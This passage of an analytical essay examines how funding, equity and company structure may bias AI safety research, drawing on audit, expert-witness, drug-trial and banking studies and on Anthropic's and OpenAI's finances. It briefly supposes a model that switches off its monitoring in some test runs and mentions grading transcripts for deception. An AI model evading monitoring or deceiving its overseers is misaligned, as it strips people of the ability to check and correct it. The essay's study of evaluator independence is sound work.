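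If that is right, asking a researcher in confidence whether she stands by a published result won't reveal this kind of bias, and neither will an anonymous staff survey. Both can still reveal pressure that staff have noticed.

In Gujarat, however, paying for accuracy seems to have helped. Bazerman and other colleagues had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests, and Duflo and colleagues saw their trial partly as a test of that claim. The two results are compatible if the obstacles were different. A pollution auditor who wants to be accurate can take a sample and send it to a laboratory. Someone who has sincerely misjudged an ambiguous case doesn't know which way to adjust, so a bonus for accuracy is unlikely to help her much.

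Otzipka and Volbert tested a more structured method, which might work better than willpower. About half of their participants filled in a table comparing each piece of evidence with three explanations: the allegation was true, it was a deliberate lie, or someone had influenced the child's account. The table had no significant effect on credibility ratings or on the choice of evidence. The online exercise took only about half an hour, so the result doesn't rule out benefits from longer training. Still, an organisation that offers a checklist as its protection against bias should have to show that the checklist works.

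### Declaring the conflict

Most journals ask authors to disclose their financial interests, on the theory that readers will then allow for any bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest generally didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and they had a reason to exaggerate more if they expected listeners to discount what they said.

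Disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the person receiving advice. In a hypothetical example, an adviser thinks a painting is worth $100 but earns more if the buyer overpays. She says $120 if she can keep her interest secret, and the buyer pays that. If she has to disclose it, she says $140, and the buyer takes off $10 and pays $130. Disclosure helps the buyer only if he takes off more than the extra $20 she added.

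In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, the same team (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both motives for exaggerating and again found that disclosure could backfire. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and social norms limit the damage. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these hopeful results don't apply well to medicine. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor's bias is usually unintentional and harder to spot. Cain has a reputational stake in the original discovery, which he helped to make, but the argument seems reasonable.

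Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and gained if the client thought a particular jar was worth more. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients. This is somewhat reassuring where clients can learn which advisers misled them, but less so for research on rare, severe failures of AI systems, because years may pass before anyone learns who was right.

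A safety paper also differs from advice about a jar because its author has usually settled on a method before writing the disclosure. If she publishes her data, readers can check the claim instead of guessing how much to discount it. Disclosure is the only way outsiders can sort a hundred studies by funder, so it is useful as a record even if it doesn't make any one paper more accurate.

### Bankers tossing coins

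Organisational culture is harder to randomly assign than pay, because experimenters can't quickly change a company's habits. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) instead recruited about 200 bank employees and reminded a randomly chosen group of them of their profession. Everyone then tossed coins in private and reported the results, earning money for some reported outcomes and none for others.

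Researchers can detect cheating in a group playing this game, but they can't tell whether any individual cheated. If 100 honest people toss a coin ten times each, they will nearly always win between 47% and 53% of the tosses. A group that reports winning much more than 53% almost certainly includes some cheats.

In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, bankers who were not reminded of their jobs reported about as many winning coin tosses as honest people would. Those who were reminded reported too many, and the researchers estimated that about 26% of them cheated. Similar reminders did not make students or employees from other industries more dishonest. The researchers concluded that the prevailing business culture in banking weakens the norm of honesty.

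The main result was open to doubt from the start. It came from one large international bank. Staff in the bank's core business were more dishonest than support staff, but the reminder affected both about equally, which is a little surprising if the culture of the core business was the cause. Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the data allowed a different interpretation.

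Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, then tried the experiment elsewhere. Inverse reported that 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia played the same game. Some individuals apparently cheated after thinking about banking, but not enough in either group to be statistically significant. The Asian sample was much larger than the original one, so a small sample is not an obvious explanation.

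The team behind the newer study approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Cohn and his co-authors replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in. They also noted that the bank they had studied had been involved in trading and investment, unlike the commercial banks in the newer study.

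Both sides could be right about the banks they studied. A study of 620 employees at one bank has a large sample of employees but only one example of a bank's culture. If half of all banks had the problem Cohn and colleagues described, two banks picked at random would both be free of it a quarter of the time, and these two volunteered. Neither experiment can therefore support a conclusion about the whole banking industry, and Rahwan and colleagues urged caution about applying the 2014 result to other populations.

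The same reasoning applies to statements about "the culture of AI labs". Researchers could learn a good deal about OpenAI from hundreds of interviews there, but very little about Google DeepMind. Anyone generalising from the organisations that admit outside researchers should also ask how many refused. A refusal is weak evidence that an organisation has something to hide, because lawyers and busy managers turn down harmless studies too.

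### Applying the results to AI research

In principle, AI evaluation could copy the Gujarat reform fairly directly. A public body would assign evaluators to companies, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests. That would change who pays AI evaluators and who controls their access to models. But re-checks are harder to interpret for AI. If a model switches off its monitoring in 1.5% of runs, an honest second team that does another 200 runs will see no cases about one time in 20. Docking the first team's pay for every mismatch would punish good work, so the pay formula would have to average over many tests, as the Gujarat formula averaged over pollutants.

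Evaluating a frontier model also takes preparation, and few organisations can do it. Duflo and colleagues expected financial auditing to need similar preparation, because an auditor must first learn the client's books, and suggested assignments longer than a year. They also thought reputation might keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few firms, but noted that in recent American history it had not been enough without oversight.

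The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. The regulator could cut off factories' electricity, and the worst polluters polluted less once it was likely to get accurate readings. Better reporting on AI models would have less effect on decisions if nobody who received the reports could impose a comparable penalty.

The bias found in the experiments on expert witnesses probably affects safety researchers too, though the sizes measured there don't carry over. A safety researcher deciding whether a transcript shows deception makes the kind of judgement that shifted most in the 2013 study. If she has also spent years with her colleagues and owns shares in the company, those ties would probably influence her at least as much as 15 minutes with a lawyer influenced the experts. However, peer reviewers and rival laboratories may push her towards accuracy, and these experiments don't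 measure how strongly. One inexpensive precaution is to have people grade transcripts without knowing which company made the model. This is easy for an outside evaluator but difficult inside a company, where staff generally recognise their own product.

All of these experiments are relevant to honest reporting, and the Gujarat trial is also relevant to effect on decisions. They provide almost no evidence about freedom of inquiry, because the participants didn't choose what to investigate. Gujarat's auditors had an official list of pollutants to measure, but safety researchers have no complete list of the ways an AI model could cause harm, and much of their work is deciding what should be on it.

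## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent research

For about thirty years, medical researchers have sorted published studies by who paid for them and counted how often the results in each group favour the funder's product. Drug trials suit this method unusually well because most trial reports name the funder, many trials address nearly the same question, and the manufacturer's preferred answer is obvious.

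The standard review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

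The review's main measure was the risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies that favour the product divided by the share of other studies that do. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For results on whether the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 in 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would. For overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, which are the closest thing in medicine to what AI safety researchers study. The interval for harms was 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

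An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), gave a figure of 4.05, which sounds far worse. But that was an odds ratio. If 70% of independent studies were favourable, the odds would be 7 to 3, and multiplying those odds by 4.05 gives about 90%. As a risk ratio, that is only 1.29. (The 70% is invented, and a lower starting point would give a bigger risk ratio.)

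### A bias that checks of method miss

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, how well they followed patients up, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that they kept people from knowing who was getting which treatment.

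Checking one sponsored trial against a checklist will therefore usually reveal nothing wrong with it. The bias becomes visible only when many sponsored trials are compared with many others. If AI research is similar, careful methods in a frontier company's safety paper are good evidence about that paper but rather weak evidence about the company's research as a whole. Checklists do catch some problems, though. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that the industry-supported ones, which pool other people's trials, had poorer methods on average.

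A sponsor can influence a trial before it starts by choosing what to measure. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) linked the advantage of for-profit drug trials mainly to surrogate endpoints, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Holman and Bruner give the example of counting irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. The sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak rival. A frontier AI company has similar choices. It can count how often its model refuses a list of harmful requests instead of studying what users manage to do with it, and it can compare the model with its own previous one instead of a competitor's safest model.

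After the trial, the sponsor can leave a disappointing result unpublished or describe it favourably. The evidence on wording is mixed. In Lundh and colleagues' review, results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), but only six papers had examined this. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that industry studies were about as likely as others to contain spin (1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34).

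The difference could also come from which drugs companies choose to test. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a company drops its weaker drugs early and pays for trials of the ones it expects to work. Sponsored trials would then come out favourably more often even if everyone ran and reported them perfectly, and a simple count of studies can't rule this out.

### The same drugs under different funders

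*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. One pair is the antidepressants Effexor, made by Wyeth, and Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Differences between the drugs cannot explain this gap, because all seventeen trials compared the same two.

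Oostrom's full published sample had 509 trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In placebo-controlled trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved the drug's maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on the placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. Across all the drugs, a drug looked about 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker rivals, but these choices can't explain the 49% difference, because Oostrom held the drug and its rival fixed.

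Trials with different funders had similar doses, lengths and patients, and these features explained only about 4% of the effect, although the interval ran from −38% to 45%. Unpublished trials seemed to matter much more. Oostrom had results from 77 of them, and adding these to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many others were probably missing, since only 23% of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the sample. When Oostrom assumed that three trials were missing for every one in the sample, and that they resembled the unpublished trials already found, the effect fell by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 90% depends heavily on these assumptions about the missing trials.

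The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that were not registered in advance. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. Still, this is some of the best evidence that an organisation gains credibility by listing its planned tests before it runs them.

More recent medical studies disagree about how large the problem is now. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of the reported effect in cardiovascular trials, but industry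 had funded 88% of those trials, leaving few others for comparison. This shortage of comparable research without industry funding is more severe in frontier AI.

### Reviews of passive smoking

The gap can be much wider when people interpret existing evidence than when they run a trial. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes how Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. According to the BMJ item, such authors were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio, and it implies that about one in seven of the other reviews reached the same conclusion.

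Here we also know who was wrong, because second-hand smoke does cause lung cancer. The European Environment Agency recounts the tobacco industry's efforts to deny this. Three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding, so a reader at the time would have had trouble sorting them by funding source.

Tobacco companies could pick authors who already doubted the evidence, so the 94% doesn't measure how many authors changed their views because they were paid. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* has the same limitation. It examined opinion pieces about a drug that helps people stop smoking, and found that 84% of those with industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest were positive about the drug, compared with 39% of the rest. But the general pattern fits the experiments on expert witnesses, whose scores shifted most on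 the scale that needed the most judgement. When a frontier company publishes test results together with an overall verdict that the risk is acceptable, readers have more reason to be wary of the verdict than of the test results.

### Who funds AI papers, and who reads them

Nobody has yet compared AI studies that address the same question but have different funders, as Oostrom did with antidepressant trials. Researchers have instead measured how much AI research is funded by companies, how widely it is cited and which topics it covers.

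In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, identifying funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and companies also contribute computing power and data.

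Gnewuch and Ruas report that between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. This comparison is less fair because the percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, which tends to favour small groups. They also state that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 was the correlation, which has to be squared to give the share of variation, so the correct figure is under 2%.

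Citations show whose work other people build on, but they don't show that industry-funded papers are biased. Researchers cite PyTorch, a programming library from Meta, for example, because they use it. If company research does have a bias, however, a large readership will spread it.

### Influence over topics

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken funding from one of them, or written a paper with its employees. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The criteria are broad and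 include a single joint paper with a Microsoft employee, which is a much weaker tie than a salary from Meta.

Authors with industry ties wrote an unusually large share of the articles on why people share misinformation, and a small share of those on how platforms themselves work. This difference could matter a great deal because the first topic directs attention to users and the second to the product. The researchers couldn't tell whether industry ties had changed authors' interests or whether companies had picked people who already studied users, which would be the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled. They also didn't test whether findings within a topic favoured industry.

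*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an essay some of the same people wrote a few months earlier, makes the wider case. One of its examples compares the statistical thresholds used in two studies. In research on whether Facebook benefited people's well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with p below 0.1. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard, which adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform (p = 0.015 before adjustment, 0.076 after) and judged this not significant. Both p-values would have passed the well-being study's threshold. The adjustment is good practice, and different teams may have different habits. Because the essay relies on chosen cases, it shows what companies can do but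 not how often they do it.

The most direct count for frontier companies is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. By the end of that period, only the universities still gave attention to ethics and bias. Keyword searches for persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and a few similar subjects matched just 4% of the companies' papers.

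Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect and attribute it to commercial incentives. But the same searches matched only 6% of papers from universities, which don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives may not be the full explanation. Limited access to data may explain part of the gap, since only companies can see how people use their products. In the unadjusted counts, safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (18%) than of the universities' (13%). The counts exclude system cards, which companies publish at release to describe a model's tests, so they miss much of what the companies disclose.

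*Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers in leading AI conferences and journals in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the main topics, although Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely dropped the subject. The count covered the field as a whole and didn't separate papers by funder.

### Permission to publish

Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to a 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made approval harder to get. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

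Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that DeepMind would hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that the rules spare researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

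That August, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the data firm Zeki, DeepMind's tighter rules for approving papers may have contributed to its loss of researchers. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic. People change jobs for many reasons, including money, but if the rules did contribute, DeepMind would be left with a larger share of researchers who don't much mind secrecy. No frontier company seems to have published its full rules for approving papers, so outsiders can't compare DeepMind's with anyone else's.

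Companies have some good reasons to withhold research. A team that finds a reliable way to get weapon-making instructions out of a model shouldn't publish the prompts, and someone who finds a security hole should normally give the owner time to fix it. Keeping a cheaper training method from competitors is a commercial decision that doesn't mislead anyone about safety, but withholding a paper because it makes the company's model look bad does mislead people. A company with a real security concern can usually still publish that a weakness exists and how serious it is, and release the details after fixing it.

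Even delaying publication can distort the record if a laboratory delays mainly bad news. Suppose a laboratory produces ten reassuring and ten worrying findings a year, spread evenly, and publishes the reassuring ones at once and the worrying ones after six months. At the end of the first year, outsiders have seen all ten reassuring findings but only five of the worrying ones, though the laboratory has suppressed nothing. By the time the other five appear, the company may have replaced the models they describe.

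### The comparison that AI safety lacks

Even a complete count of AI safety papers by funder couldn't show whether a company's good results came from bias or from a safer model. That would require teams with different stakes in the outcome to test the same model version for the same behaviour and publish every result. Outsiders can seldom do this without the company's help.

The outside team wouldn't have to be neutral. Oostrom found the largest sponsorship effect, 83%, when comparing only industry-funded trials, in which rival companies had opposite interests. Frontier companies could test each other's models under an agreed plan. A consistent gap between each company's results on its own models and its rivals' results on the same models would be informative whichever side was right.

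Researchers would also have to decide which results favour the funder, which is harder for AI than for drugs. A finding that a model can break into secure networks could both alarm regulators and impress investors. Universities and nonprofits also have an interest in the results, since a frightening one can bring attention and donations. Anyone coding the studies would have to define "favourable" before reading the results.

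The number of studies also limits such comparisons. If half of independent studies favoured a model, and company studies had the same bias that Lundh and colleagues found in drug results, researchers would need about 200 comparable studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from the five companies combined in just over five years, but they covered a wide range of questions.

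## Financial filings and employment contracts

Sorting AI papers by funder can show that a company paid for the work, but not how much the researchers stood to gain. Company documents sometimes give the amount. When a US company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it has to publish a prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus, which makes it better evidence than an interview. But it is written for investors, so it lists the shares held by directors and top executives, not those held by the researcher who decides whether a test result is alarming.

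Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, added third-quarter figures on 2 November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal, the company offered about 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest IPO on record. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue.

### What the founders own and have pledged

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to a Financial Express report on the prospectus. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, held the most, with 245,259,100 shares worth about $20.4 billion at $83 each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave Amodei with about $4.1 billion.

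If Anthropic cancelled a release for safety reasons and its share price fell by 10%, Amodei would lose about $2.0 billion without the pledge. With it, he would lose about $0.4 billion, and the causes he would have funded would lose the other $1.6 billion.

These figures are somewhat too high. The listed holding includes shares that Amodei can vote on other holders' behalf, as well as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price and so are worth less than the shares themselves. Founders also face swings of this size anyway. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares closed their first day 17.1% above the offer price, then fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next morning. That fall, which had nothing to do with safety, cost Amodei up to $2.4 billion on paper.

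The pledge also leaves other interests in place. Someone who badly wants to fund a cause will mind losing the $1.6 billion. If Amodei valued a dollar for his causes half as much as a dollar of his own, the 10% fall would feel like a loss of $1.2 billion. If he valued them equally, the pledge would make no difference to how large the loss felt. He would still have the status of running one of the world's most valuable companies. He would also keep his share of control, because the founders' majority vote comes from a special share that carries no claim on profits.

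The founders could also go back on their pledge. According to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), the IPO documents describe it as revocable and not legally binding. An outsider who thinks Amodei is as likely to break the pledge as keep it would estimate Amodei's expected personal loss from a 10% fall at $1.2 billion, not $0.4 billion.

His record counts in his favour. In 2010, as a student, he joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity. But Sam Bankman-Fried joined too, and he later went to prison for fraud. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A completed gift is much better evidence than a pledge. The same story reports that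 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

### Staff shares

The founders' listed holdings add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or $141 billion at the offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. If both figures describe the same holdings, these non-founders had roughly 3.2 billion shares and options, worth up to $260 billion. So most of the financial stake inside Anthropic probably belongs to people the founders' pledge doesn't cover.

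Suppose a hypothetical safety researcher has 50,000 shares, sells a tenth on the first day and keeps 45,000. A 10% fall from the offer price would then cost her about $370,000. That is around a year's base pay for a senior engineer at the company, based on the range of $320,000 to $405,000 that Fore (2026) gives in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Amodei's loss after the pledge would be about a thousand times larger but wouldn't affect how he lives, whereas hers might determine whether she can buy a house. Since people like her run the tests and interpret the transcripts, their shares may deserve more attention than the founders' shares.

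She can't end the conflict by selling everything immediately, because of the lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after an IPO. Anthropic's staff can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, and KSL reports that many can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders must hold most of theirs until the third-quarter results of 2027 or for a year, whichever is sooner, though they can transfer up to 29% about six months earlier.

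After the early sales, most staff must use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. A researcher who sees a bad test result therefore can't sell the next morning, although she may still hope that the result comes out after her sale date. According to Mint, the plans also let executives talk more openly with staff. Without them, concern about insider trading would give a company a good reason to tell very few people about a bad result.

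About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, less than a tenth of what they seem to own.

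The match is generous, but it gives altruistic employees a larger interest in the share price. If a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares, her causes receive 40,000, so each $1 fall in the share price costs them $40,000 instead of the $10,000 they would lose without the match.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which received 5% of the company's shares, also gains when the company's valuation rises. UA.News reports that its stake can grow by two percentage points when the valuation rises more than 50% above the IPO level, at about $124.50 a share. The fund would then hold 7% of a company worth over 50% more, so its stake would more than double in value. Anthropic has said that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving and that it will report on its activities. But The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns,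 without the minimum yearly payout or public tax returns of a charitable foundation. Even if the fund does a great deal of good, that would be almost no evidence of whether Anthropic would stop a dangerous release.

### Paying evaluators in cash

One remedy is to pay only cash to the people who judge risk, as *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes. A commenter set out the strongest objection they knew of. If evaluators own shares, a decision that hurts the company is a costly signal, meaning one that someone untrustworthy would find too expensive to copy. Colleagues would also see evaluators who own shares as part of the same group and might accept an unwelcome decision from them more readily.

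The same commenter thought the case for equity was good if all evaluators were incorruptible. That is a lot to assume, since a short meeting with a lawyer shifted professionals' scores in the expert-witness experiment. Cash looks better to us, especially for the few people who sign off on risk. It wouldn't make them independent, because they would still want to keep their jobs and their friends.

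Anthropic has also tried to select staff who care less about money. Fore cites an Axios report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they wouldn't be happy. The question might put off a few people who care mainly about money, but the right answer is easy to guess, and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching.

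### The computing bill

A company's debts affect which decisions its leaders can make, whatever they own personally. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. If sales stayed at that level, a year's revenue would be about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due, which doesn't include salaries.

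Anthropic is in no immediate danger, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and has since raised over $100 billion more. Its payments in later years are harder to cover. If the remaining $825.6 billion were spread evenly over nine more years (an assumption, though some of the contracts run for ten), Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue.

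Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* calculates that the third quarter's 47% growth, if it continued, would bring in $200 billion over the next four quarters. But many customers can stop buying at any time, and five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Anthropic can't freely cancel many of its own computing contracts, and has to pay whether or not it uses the computers.

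How much this affects a safety decision depends on how long the decision lasts. Suppose a three-month delay to one model sends some customers to a rival and loses Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue. That is $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of its September cash, which it can easily afford. If it stopped training and selling new models indefinitely, it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars unless someone else agreed to take over the computers. A delayed release is therefore decent evidence that findings affect decisions, but only weak evidence that the company would accept a long halt.

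The creditors also have mixed interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts the commitments to Google at about $121 billion and to Amazon at about $110 billion, and each company owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. They want Anthropic to keep buying from them, but as shareholders they would also suffer if a disaster destroyed the company.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning has some value because it makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were misled. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus for the blog thezvi, thought the company had nonetheless played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would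 slow frontier AI development only alongside the rest of the industry, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

### Stakes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so outsiders know less about who owns what. Its staff have sold shares in private rounds, including about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic arranged similar but smaller sales before it listed. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that people with two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares in 2025, up to a limit of $2 million each. These sales reduce an employee's financial stake in the company's next decision, but the company chooses when they happen and who may take part.

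Staff shares may have influenced who runs OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, "who held valuable equity in the company". A sale of staff shares was pending at the time. Employees may also have liked Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly, so nobody can say how much the money mattered. But the episode supports an argument in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* that a company has a strong incentive never to pause if doing so would anger staff who could take their skills to a competitor.

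The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, owned 26% of it after a restructuring in October 2025. The stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by staff of two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Directors with ambitious plans for grants have much the same reason to protect the share price as Anthropic's founders do, even though none of the money would go to them personally.

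The assessment also notes that two directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, though it is hard to say whether it favours faster releases or more caution. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the next one quickly, but it has a lot to lose if that model leaks its clients' data. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

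Google DeepMind staff hold stock in the parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. Suppose a safety finding would cut the value of a company's main AI model by 30%. The company's shares would lose about 30% if the model were the whole business, but about 3% if it made up a tenth of the company's value. A DeepMind researcher therefore has a smaller stake in a single result than someone with the same dollar amount of stock in a company that only sells AI, unless investors think the rest of Alphabet depends on winning in AI.

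She also has a small stake in a competitor. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Alphabet's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $10.7 billion of gains on shares it owned, including shares in Anthropic.

### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Vested equity is stock that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

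Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to, and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, removed the terms from its exit papers, and released people from their non-disparagement agreements unless those agreements bound both sides.

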